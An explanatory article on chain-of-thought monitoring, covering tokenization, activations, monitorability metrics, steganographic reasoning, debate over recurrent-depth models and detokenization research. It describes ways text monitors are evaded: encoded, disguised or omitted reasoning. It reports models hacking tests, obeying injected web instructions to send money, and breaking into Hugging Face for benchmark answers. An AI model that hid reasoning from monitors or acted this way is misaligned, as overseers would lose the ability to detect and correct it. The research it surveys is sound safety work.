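# What Token-Level Monitors Miss When Models Compute in Other Units

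## What a monitor reads and what a model computes with

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT). Developers read it, or have a second model read it, to catch cheating, deception or preparation for something worse. A token monitor is a person or another model that judges a model by reading its text.

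Reading a model's text works as oversight only if the text reflects the parts of the computation that matter. The model computes with long lists of numbers rather than text, and these may represent several words as a single item or hold a plan for a while before any of it is written. How much a reader misses as a result is mostly an empirical question, but the experiments are hard to understand without a fairly exact picture of what happens between one word and the next.

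### From a string to the next token

The unfinished sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" is a string of 32 characters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the string into tokens, which are items of a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. A typical tokenizer might produce seven tokens, one for each word together with any preceding space. It splits rarer words into several tokens.

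Many vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding. As the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe it, the procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary, and repeats the last two steps until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Short pieces stay in the vocabulary after longer ones are added, so a text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives an example from the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, where "The" is one token but "T" and "he" are tokens too. The split a tokenizer normally produces is the canonical tokenization, and every other valid split is non-canonical. Models that work on single bytes or characters don't have this ambiguity.

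The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes each layer as reading from the running vector at a position and adding its own result back in. Inside a layer, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* outlines, attention blocks move information between token positions, and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) process what is already at each position. Attention cannot use later positions, so the position of " Bridge" can draw on the earlier token " Golden" but not on the later token " San".

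The vectors the model computes at each position and layer are its activations. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it computes 224 vectors for seven tokens, or a little over 900,000 numbers. The model turns the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token, here most likely " Francisco". That completes one forward pass, and the software then appends the new token and runs the model again on eight tokens.

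Activations can represent more than the next word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that translates activations into readable text. For a simple couplet, the translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the word. Someone reading only the output would have seen no sign of this plan until the word appeared.

### What passes from one step to the next

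The whole loop fits on one line, which Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give in *State over Tokens*:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(k) is the token sequence after k steps, M is the model together with the random draw, and ⊕ appends the newly drawn token. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board before each reset. This person would write down intermediate results but leave out much of the mental arithmetic behind them, and might use abbreviations that nobody else could follow.

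Serving software keeps a key–value cache as well as the tokens, but the cache only saves recomputation. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes how it stores, at every layer, vectors derived from the activations at all earlier positions, and grows by one entry with each generated token. Attention doesn't extend to later positions, so the activations at " Bridge" are the same however the sentence continues, and the model could rebuild the entire cache from the tokens alone. Once the weights and the earlier tokens are fixed, the only new information a step adds for later steps is which token the software drew.

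While the model processes " Francisco", its attention blocks can use what it computed earlier at " Bridge". Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. In a standard transformer, hidden computation can then move up or right, but never down. A result from layer 30 at " San" can feed layer 31 at the next position, but it cannot feed layer 2 there. It can return to the bottom of the stack only through the token the model writes. This is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, hold that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the written text at some point.

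A token carries at most 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,768 items and 17 bits with one of 131,072, whereas *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between models, puts the raw capacity of one activation vector above 40,000 bits. The second figure measures storage capacity, not how much of it the model uses. The survey adds that sampling a token discards information about the alternatives and the model's uncertainty between them, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes much the same point about written reasoning. Both slightly overstate the loss, because what the model computed in its lower and middle layers stays in the cache, where higher layers can use it at later positions. However, sampling does prevent the final vector from being passed back to the first layer.

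Some models depart from this standard design. Coconut, a method that *The Weight of Silence* examines, feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, and models with recurrent depth apply the same layers repeatedly before they write a token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a model's outputs as a readable bottleneck only under certain conditions. One is that the outputs still come from the vocabulary whose meanings the model learned from human-understandable material, which rules Coconut out.

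### String, tokens and activations

A run of a model thus leaves three records of the same event, and they are not interchangeable.

| Record | In the example | How to recover it | Who normally has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character string | 32 characters | Decode the tokens | Human readers and monitors that read text |
| Token sequence | 7 vocabulary numbers | Re-encode the string, which usually but not always gives the same tokens | Serving and training software that logs them |
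| Activations | About 900,000 numbers | Run the tokens through the model's weights | Whoever runs the model |

Re-encoding a string does not always recover the tokens the model generated. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the website of the widely used model-serving program vLLM, gives an example from the developers of Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research framework for training agents. A model may generate "HAVING" as "H" plus "AVING", but re-encoding the stored word may yield "HAV" plus "ING". Dong and Qin measured how often this happens by decoding and re-encoding output from four models. Up to 5.2% of the outputs came back with a different token sequence, but no more than 0.08% of the tokens changed in any setting. The rate depends on the task. In one set of samples, the mismatch affected 1 of 1,536 answers to addition problems and 25 of 768 solutions to mathematics word problems.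 For ordinary output, then, the string is a very good but imperfect substitute for the tokens.

The Agent Lightning developers say that the interfaces software usually uses to call models have historically returned only strings. They worked with the vLLM team to add an option that returns token numbers, available since vLLM version 0.10.2. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, OpenAI's public interface exposes token probabilities but not token numbers. A "token monitor" therefore usually receives a string rather than the other model's tokens, and if the monitor is itself a language model, its own tokenizer splits that string into tokens again.

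Text monitors differ in how much of the text they read. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares a CoT-only monitor, which reads only the reasoning; an action-only monitor, which reads the tool calls, their results and the final answer; and an "all-messages" monitor, which reads everything (others call this full context). Averaged over the study's tests, CoT-only monitors did much better than action-only ones, and all-messages monitors did best. The action-only score also gives some idea of how well overseers could monitor a model if its reasoning were no longer readable.

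Other monitors read activations, the vectors a model computes internally, instead of text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors, and it takes little extra compute to run because the model has already produced them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The study covers user inputs and does not establish whether a probe would detect reasoning that a model keeps out of its text.

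Anthropic's translation method is more relevant to that problem, but it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. The translations also sometimes contain invented details.

### How good is a monitor?

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is about to do harm. The property can also be benign. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's companion post to the study, mentions whether a model relied on a particular hint. By this definition, monitorability depends only on whether the monitor can identify the property from what it sees, even if the text doesn't reflect everything the model computed.

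Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French under a monitor that cannot read French. The monitor fails even though all the information is in the text. A better monitor would fix that, but no text monitor can recover something that never influenced the text.

The simplest measure is recall, also called the true positive rate, which is the share of runs with misbehavior that the monitor flagged. If a model sabotages its task in 50 test runs and the monitor flags 45 of them, recall is 90%. Because 50 runs is a small sample, a standard 95% interval extends from about 79% to 96%. The pattern of the five misses also matters. A second monitor reading the same text might catch most of them if they are scattered at random, but it will miss them again if they are exactly the runs in which the model wrote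 nothing about the sabotage.

Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a monitor that flags everything scores 100%. So Guan and colleagues multiply it by the true negative rate, the share of innocent runs that the monitor doesn't flag. Say the test also contains 950 innocent runs and the monitor wrongly flags 95 of them. The true negative rate is 90% and the product is 0.81. A monitor that flags everything gets 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss gets 0.25. Even at 0.81, reviewers would find that only 45 of the 140 flagged runs were bad.

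Calculating these numbers requires knowing which runs were bad. One method Guan and colleagues use is to set a coding task that has no honest solution, so a model whose code passes the tests must have subverted them. Another is to change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour shifts. In one test, they give the model cybersecurity questions and tell it in half the runs that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of the subject. They then check whether a monitor can find signs in the reasoning that the warning influenced the model.

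### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

The French example involves no concealment. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three behaviours that people casually treat as one when text does hide something.

Steganographic messaging uses ordinary-looking text to hide information the sender already knows. For example, two sisters planning a surprise party might agree that a postcard mentioning rain means the cake is ready. The sender knows the cake is ready before she writes the postcard, and the postcard only communicates it.

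Encoded reasoning is different because the text is load-bearing, meaning that the writer needs it to get to the result. For example, a shopper might add up a basket on the back of an envelope in a private shorthand. Other people can't follow the shorthand, but they can tell that it is some kind of working. If one line is smudged, the total comes out wrong.

In steganographic reasoning, a model writes text that appears to be about one thing and uses it to work out another. For example, a woman is keeping track of what a party costs while her husband, who must not find out, sits beside her. She writes a note about the garden, using the number of seedlings to record the running total, and reads the last number back before adding the next bill. Her husband sees only a note about gardening, but a smudged number would still make her total wrong because she calculates from what she wrote.

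Sources use these terms inconsistently. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), by Skaf and colleagues, uses "steganographic" for what Schulz and colleagues classify as encoded reasoning. Schulz's earlier *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses "encoded reasoning" as an umbrella term that includes steganography. In *NEST* (2026), "steganographic CoT" means secret reasoning within innocuous text, which is close to the strict sense above. A report that a model has "learned steganography" could therefore refer to any of the three, so it helps to check whether the text looked ordinary and whether the model needed it. "Hidden" is also relative, because Skaf and colleagues define obfuscated reasoning with respect to a particular monitor, and a stronger monitor may detect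 it.

### Five ways for text to fail a reader

Not every failure involves a code or a disguise. The possibilities, roughly in order of how much of the meaning is still on the page, are these:

1. Multi-token units. A model may represent several tokens as one thing, an internal unit, as when its early layers join " Golden", " Gate" and " Bridge" (a process known as detokenization). Someone who examines the text token by token is then looking at the wrong pieces.
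2. Segmentation. "H" plus "AVING" and "HAV" plus "ING" look identical in print, so anything that depended on the cut would be invisible in the string.
3. Encoding. The reasoning is on the page and the model needs it, but the reader cannot follow it.
4. Disguise. The reader can follow the text perfectly well and takes it to be about the garden.
5. Omission. The model does the work in its activations and writes none of it down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an industry brief, concedes that CoT monitoring will fail to catch harms that take no complex reasoning.

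## Three views on whether reading the text is enough

Researchers largely agree on how a model gets from one token to the next, but they disagree about what a reader can learn from the text. Some think that the most dangerous plans are too long for a model to work out without writing, and that models write mostly in plain language. Others doubt that plain-looking language is good evidence of what the model uses it for. The dominant concern in the autumn of 2026 was that newer models get more done before they write anything.

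*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is how well a reader can follow the written reasoning, from coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the answer is written down. The French reasoning in Guan and colleagues' example had full coverage but was illegible to its monitor. "The answer is clearly 7" is legible but covers almost nothing. Worries about private meanings concern legibility, including text that only seems legible, while worries about models writing less concern coverage.

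### Hard reasoning has to pass through the text

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published what became the standard case for CoT monitoring. Korbak and colleagues start with how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many problems, and the training software scores each result and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the result, the written reasoning, much like the activations, can take whatever form helps the model reach a good answer. Penalising a model for saying in its answer that it intends to cheat puts no direct pressure on it to leave that intention out of its reasoning. Older models that write out steps only because a user asks are different, since their training pushed those steps to look helpful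 and harmless like the rest of their output.

The authors' main argument is that a model must write down some of its reasoning to carry out the harms that worry them most, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or copying its own weights out of a company's servers. These harms take planning, and planning takes working memory to hold intermediate results. In a standard transformer, a long enough plan has to use the written tokens as that memory. If people can read those tokens, they have a chance to catch the plan before the model carries it out.

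A transformer's architecture doesn't guarantee that people can read its chain of thought (CoT). Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings that nobody else could decode. They expect otherwise because models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and so have a strong tendency to use words as people do. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines two claims, that a transformer must use its CoT as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand that CoT by default. The first claim rests on the network's design, while the second rests on how developers have trained models so far, which further training could change.

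As a simplification, let d be the longest chain of steps a model can complete without writing, and h the length of the chain that some harmful act requires. If h is larger than d, the model has to write down intermediate results to complete the act. With d = 10 and h = 30, it has to do so at least twice. But those results don't have to be incriminating, and might be just a file path and a date. Korbak and colleagues accept this. Their property guarantees that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but they say the text could look benign on a hard task while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

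Models also write out reasoning they don't strictly need, which has been useful in practice. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in their tests have written "Let's hack". Others, tricked by instructions planted in a web page, have written that they were sending money because the website told them to. Reading the CoT can also help evaluators notice when a model has recognised that it is being tested, or has failed because of a bug in the testing software.

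CoT monitoring gives much weaker assurance when a model writes out its reasoning from habit than when it has to. Monitoring can still catch cheating that the model happens to write about, but an innocent-looking CoT is good evidence of innocence only if the model could not have misbehaved without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from habit. A model might lose the habit if it learns that someone reads its CoT, or if a developer rewards it for keeping its CoT short.

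The paper also describes how developers could accidentally destroy monitorability. One way is to use more RL. Training data that came almost entirely from people or human judgements kept a model's language close to ours, but scoring outcomes gives a model no particular reason to stay legible. Another way is to score the reasoning itself, for example for brevity or the absence of offensive content, since a model may then learn to write acceptable reasoning that reflects its decisions less well. New architectures that let a model reason at length in its activations could also make the text unnecessary.

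Indirect pressure on the CoT is harder to avoid. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers more pleasing can affect the reasoning too. If human raters see the CoT, it may influence their ratings, which then feed into later training. Even using the monitor to improve training carries a risk. Suppose a developer reads CoTs to find tasks on which models cheat, fixes those tasks and trains again. After several rounds, the tasks that still reward cheating will tend to be ones where the CoT did not reveal it.

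At least one of these breakages has already happened by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded some models' CoTs during RL, investigated, and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), the reviewer for the safety research group Redwood Research wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is a fairly good result, but OpenAI had to investigate after the fact to get it.

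Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend only that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For instance, if a model becomes less readable during training, its developer might go back to an earlier version. They don't ask developers to promise to preserve the CoT in its present form in all circumstances, because they think some ways of supervising reasoning directly might improve a model's behaviour more than they damage monitoring. They call CoT monitoring an additional safety layer and warn against a false sense of security.

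Their expectation about plain language still looked sound eight months later, in March 2026, when OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" but warned that this might not last.

### Text that looks normal may prove little

Suppose a monitor reads ten pages of sensible working and finds nothing wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) draws on the classical theory of steganography to argue that this is weaker evidence than it seems.

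In that theory, a hiding scheme is secure if nobody can statistically distinguish its output from a reference distribution, the texts or images an innocent sender would produce. If the two distributions are identical, no test of the text alone can work, because any detector that flags a share p of the innocent texts must flag the same share of the doctored ones. Its product score, as defined by Guan and colleagues, is then p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25, the score of a coin toss.

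When a hiding scheme is imperfect, as real ones often are, a detector can look for small deviations from the reference. An auditor who suspects that someone is hiding messages in photographs can take thousands of untouched photographs with the same camera and compare them. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can do the equivalent for a model's reasoning. To collect CoTs known to be benign, an auditor would first need a test for hidden reasoning, but the auditor wants the collection because no such test exists.

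Taking the reference from another source doesn't remove this circularity. What counts as normal reasoning varies a great deal across models and training procedures, so text from a trusted model may be a poor guide to text from a suspect one. An older version of the suspect model has a similar drawback, because training can change a model's style for harmless reasons.

Researchers often ask another language model whether a CoT looks suspicious or hard to read. Anwar and colleagues object that this assumes hidden content will look strange. Odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a passage in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, uses words oddly, and they consider it unclear whether the passage is harmless or an attempt to encode something. Researchers have also designed schemes that hide content in text statistically the same as ordinary text. A monitor that looks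 for strangeness will therefore raise false alarms about harmless odd text and miss content hidden by these schemes.

The underlying distinction is between the information a text contains and the information a particular reader can use. An encrypted document keeps all its content but is nearly useless to anyone with limited computing power and no key. The husband reading the garden note is worse off than someone with an encrypted file, because he thinks he has understood the note.

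This directly challenges the argument from necessity. If a model needs its notes to finish a hard task, the notes must contain something useful to the model, but a monitor may not get the same information from them. We can only infer that it does if we expect models to use words roughly as we do. Reading the text cannot confirm this, since a well-disguised text would read just as well. Anwar and colleagues propose examining behaviour instead, by measuring how much more a text helps an agent that can decode it than one that cannot. They call this difference the steganographic gap.

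This argument is about what a normal-looking text can prove, and it leaves open how often models hide anything. Anwar and colleagues write only about early signs of steganographic ability and what could follow if it matures. Someone who agrees with Korbak and colleagues could accept every step and reply that a model trained on human writing starts out with no private code. On this view, something in training would have to produce one, and until that happens, the ordinary meaning of a text is the best guess at what the model uses it for. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it depends on knowing what current models can hide, which researchers can learn only by testing them.

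### Models work out more and write less

The public dispute that broke out in September 2026 centred on neither of these arguments. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported, in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a technique used in OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra would cause it to reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, the repeated use of the same layers before a model writes a token. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, first reacted by writing that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

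Greenblatt had recently relied on CoT transcripts when he led Redwood's investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several OpenAI models had broken into its systems in July, and according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), they were after the answers to a benchmark test. In a post that Gizmodo quotes, Greenblatt said that a lack of CoT transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation". Outsiders could use the transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had organised the attack, though reading the reasoning had not prevented it.

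Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His main evidence was that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Hashim explains that depth limits how much a model can compute before it has to write something down, and that GPT-4 could not get far in one step. A model at most twice as deep should still need to write out much of its working.

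On September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", and called this extremely concerning. His observation is compatible with Pachocki's figure. Depth limits how many operations a model can perform one after another, but a better-trained model may get more reasoning out of the same number of operations, so d can grow even if the number of layers hardly changes.

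Some critics worried less about Astra itself than about what would follow it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports a fear that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models reasoned in a way that was completely opaque to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki and his critics thus feared much the same race, but they disagreed about what would start it and how much of the loss in monitorability was due to architecture. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

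On September 6, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is OpenAI's "primary bet" for finding out whether the values a model shows in training carry over to new situations. He argues that much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the reasoning it writes, so if developers reward only the outcome and leave the reasoning alone, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI hid the CoT of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users. One reason was that competitors could have trained their own models on it, but Pachocki says the more important reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look presentable.

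Pachocki doesn't expect a model to write down misaligned tendencies that it can act on without written reasoning. In his account, monitoring shows the additional ability that written reasoning provides. The bet therefore doesn't cover what a model can do without that reasoning, which he says is growing.

He writes that OpenAI's evaluations show its ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives several causes. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep supervision away from the reasoning. Models are also getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And improvements in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, make models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

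Strictly speaking, only the last of these is thinning. A model that can manipulate its own reasoning might shorten or disguise it, and if it disguised it, Pachocki would face the difficulty that Anwar and colleagues describe. So far the evidence suggests that Astra writes less of its reasoning, not that it writes in code. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text. According to Axios, the company also told reporters that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

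If Pachocki is right about pretraining, monitoring can get worse even when nobody makes a mistake or adopts a risky design. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote, draws that conclusion from two indirect measures. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability is how well it can follow instructions about what its CoT may contain while still solving the task. The researchers call both imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover makes a similar case about perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lowering perplexity is nearly the whole purpose of pretraining, and draganover argues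 that doing so consistently increases what models can do without written reasoning.

This would make the problem harder to fix by agreement. Companies could promise not to use deep recurrence, and an auditor could check that they hadn't. It is hard to imagine them promising not to make their models better at predicting text, although a limit on overall progress would have that effect. Pachocki doubts that any lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. He hasn't given up on CoT monitoring, and hopes to learn how different training objectives interact and to build monitors that use a model's activations along with its text.

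### Where the views part

People on several sides of this argument helped write the 2025 position paper, which had 41 authors. Pachocki was one of them, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and so were Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Tomek Korbak, the first author, later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the company's November study. The position paper listed new architectures among the threats to monitoring, and predicted that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models learned to do more in their activations. The thinning argument is largely a claim that one of these warnings is coming true.

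People who are sceptical of normal-looking text still try to make it useful. Usman Anwar, the lead author of the argument about reference distributions, has since worked on making CoTs more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its CoT carries information about the model's output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. OpenAI no longer relies on text alone. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal use whose first layer consists of activation probes, with a model-based reviewer and investigating agents above it.

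The remaining dispute is mostly factual. Monitoring rests on the assumption that the words in the text are close to the units of meaning the model works with. If models join tokens into larger units, or if the way software splits a string into tokens carries information of its own, a monitor could misread even an entirely honest CoT. How much this matters depends on whether the difference ever changes what a reader would conclude about the model's behaviour.

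The disagreement between Korbak and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues depends on whether a model can do hard reasoning in text that people cannot follow or that seems to be about something else, and whether ordinary training ever teaches it to do so without anyone asking. If models can do this easily, their need to write out their reasoning no longer protects the reader, because a monitor could read all the necessary text and learn nothing from it. If it is very difficult for them, the missing reference distribution is a smaller problem in practice than in theory. It would also help to know whether a second model could remove any private meaning by rewording the text, because overseers could then defend against hidden content without having to recognise it.

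Pachocki and Greenblatt consider it important how much reasoning a model can complete without text, and how quickly that amount is growing. That amount must be compared with how much reasoning serious harm requires, about which Korbak and colleagues are openly uncertain in their 2025 paper. They think many of the worst outcomes probably require long planning, especially those in which a model must also avoid detection, but they expect this to become less true as people give AI systems more responsibility. An agent that already has permission to delete a company's backups, for example, needs little planning to do so.

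## Do models' multi-token units hide meaning from a reader?

Llama-2-7b, a language model Meta released in 2023, receives the word "northeastern" as four tokens: " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of them means north or east, but the model has little trouble with the word. Its early layers join the tokens into one internal unit, a process called detokenization. A unit can also be a name such as "Neil Young", or a phrase like "break a leg" whose meaning doesn't follow from its words.

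When multi-token units are ordinary words and names, they seem to hide almost nothing from a competent reader. The model builds each unit from tokens that are all on the page, and another reader of the same language can build it too. But a simple filter that judges tokens one at a time can miss the meaning, and so can a competent reader when a word means something to a model that it doesn't mean to people.

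### How the pieces come together

A model forms its representation of a whole word or name at the last token, because attention reaches only earlier positions. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that at " Space", the text could still turn out to be about the Space Needle, a space station or the film *Space Jam*.

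*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps by which Llama-2-7b combines the pieces of a word. First, attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first for two or three layers, after which this attention falls by up to 90%. MLP blocks then add a vector for the whole word at the last piece's position.

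To check whether these additions matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP updates that resembled the whole word. Only about 5% of layers had such updates, but without them the share of words the researchers could recover from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates had little effect. The researchers also split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. It got 88% right with no deletions, 74% with random deletions, and 41% without the updates that carried the country's name.

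The last piece of a word has to draw on the right earlier tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, explained part of how this happens without running a model at all. They worked out from the weights of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, how strongly each token in the vocabulary attracts attention from every other token in the first layer. The relevant part of the attention score is

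e(i) W e(j)ᵀ / (σ(i) σ(j))

Here e(i) and e(j) are the vectors GPT-2 looks up for the current token and an earlier one, W is a matrix of learned weights, and the σ terms rescale the vectors. GPT-2 computes these scores in several parallel "heads", each with its own W. In one head, when the current token is "iens", " sap" scores highest of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and "Al" second, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Other terms in the score favour nearby positions, so the head attends mainly to tokens that are both related and close. This doesn't explain why the effect disappears when a word is already a single token.

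Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the mechanism in more models. They split words that are normally one token into pieces, fed the pieces to a model, and compared the result with the intact word. In Llama-2-7b, the result for " po" plus "or" was very close to "poor", but the result for " err" plus "or" was far from "error". They then ran the split "error" again and replaced the output of one early attention block, at the position of "or", with the output from the "poor" run. The activations moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between the two runs.

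Other pairs shared their first piece, such as " fo" plus "lder" and " fo" plus "od". For these, replacing the attention output had almost no effect, but replacing the MLP output in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. So attention carries over the identity of the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found this split between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Models with rotary position encoding, a common way for recent models to represent token order, needed one to five layers to combine the pieces. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

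The two studies differ on what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an "inner lexicon". When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up and down, the match with the intact word changed smoothly, with no threshold at which a stored entry seemed to switch on, so "lexicon" is a loose name for a continuous computation. Their method compares each word with its single-token version, so it doesn't show whether rare names and technical terms, which have no such version, go through the same process.

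Models also use these units in later computation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy whole words or names, alongside others that copy one token at a time. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and had it repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. With token-copying heads disabled in the same way, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. Disabling the whole-word heads hurt translation and synonym tasks but not verbatim copying. This is mildly reassuring for someone reading the text, because the units preserved its ordinary meaning in these tests.

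### Token erasure and the implicit vocabulary

Feucht and colleagues (2024) found that detokenization leaves a trace in the activations. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of text. Each probe takes the activation vector at one position and layer and predicts the current token, the next one or one of the three before it. The researchers then tested the probes on statements of fact such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica".

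At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy in identifying both the current token and the preceding ones dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. After a few layers, a probe could no longer easily recover " Star" or " Wars" from the activation at " Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. They saw the same pattern at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

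They used the effect to list a model's units. Let δ be the amount by which a probe's probability for the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9. The erasure score of a sequence of n tokens is then

ψ = (sum of δ for tokens inside the sequence − sum of δ for tokens before it) / (1 + 2n)

Each position in the sequence contributes two values of δ, for the two tokens before it, and the last position contributes one more for itself. Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". Suppose δ is 0.8 for every token of the word and 0.1 for the tokens before it. The whole word scores (4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1) / 7, or about 0.41. For "g" and "ary" alone, the values for the erased "Cal" are subtracted because it is outside the sequence, and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 − 0.1) / 5, or −0.02. The formula therefore tends to score complete units higher than fragments.

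An algorithm then cuts each document into non-overlapping sequences, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Any multi-token sequence that occurs more than once goes on the list. Feucht and colleagues ran this on 500 Wikipedia articles.

| | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of token vocabulary | About 32,000 | About 128,000 |
| Sequences recovered | 1,808 | 892 |
| Share that are multi-token words or names | 44.9% | 5% |
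| Examples | "northernmost", "Czech Republic", "began operations" | "gold medalists", "by per capita income", "Frank Lloyd" |

For Llama-2-7b, 30.6% of the list were words and 14.3% were names (precision). Recall was only 1.6% for both, so the method missed nearly all the multi-token words and names in the articles. The list also contains apparent mistakes, such as "enn State", but nobody has a true list of a model's units to check it against. Llama-3-8b's percentage may be low because its larger vocabulary already includes many words that Llama-2-7b has to assemble, which would leave mostly longer phrases and chunks of code to find.

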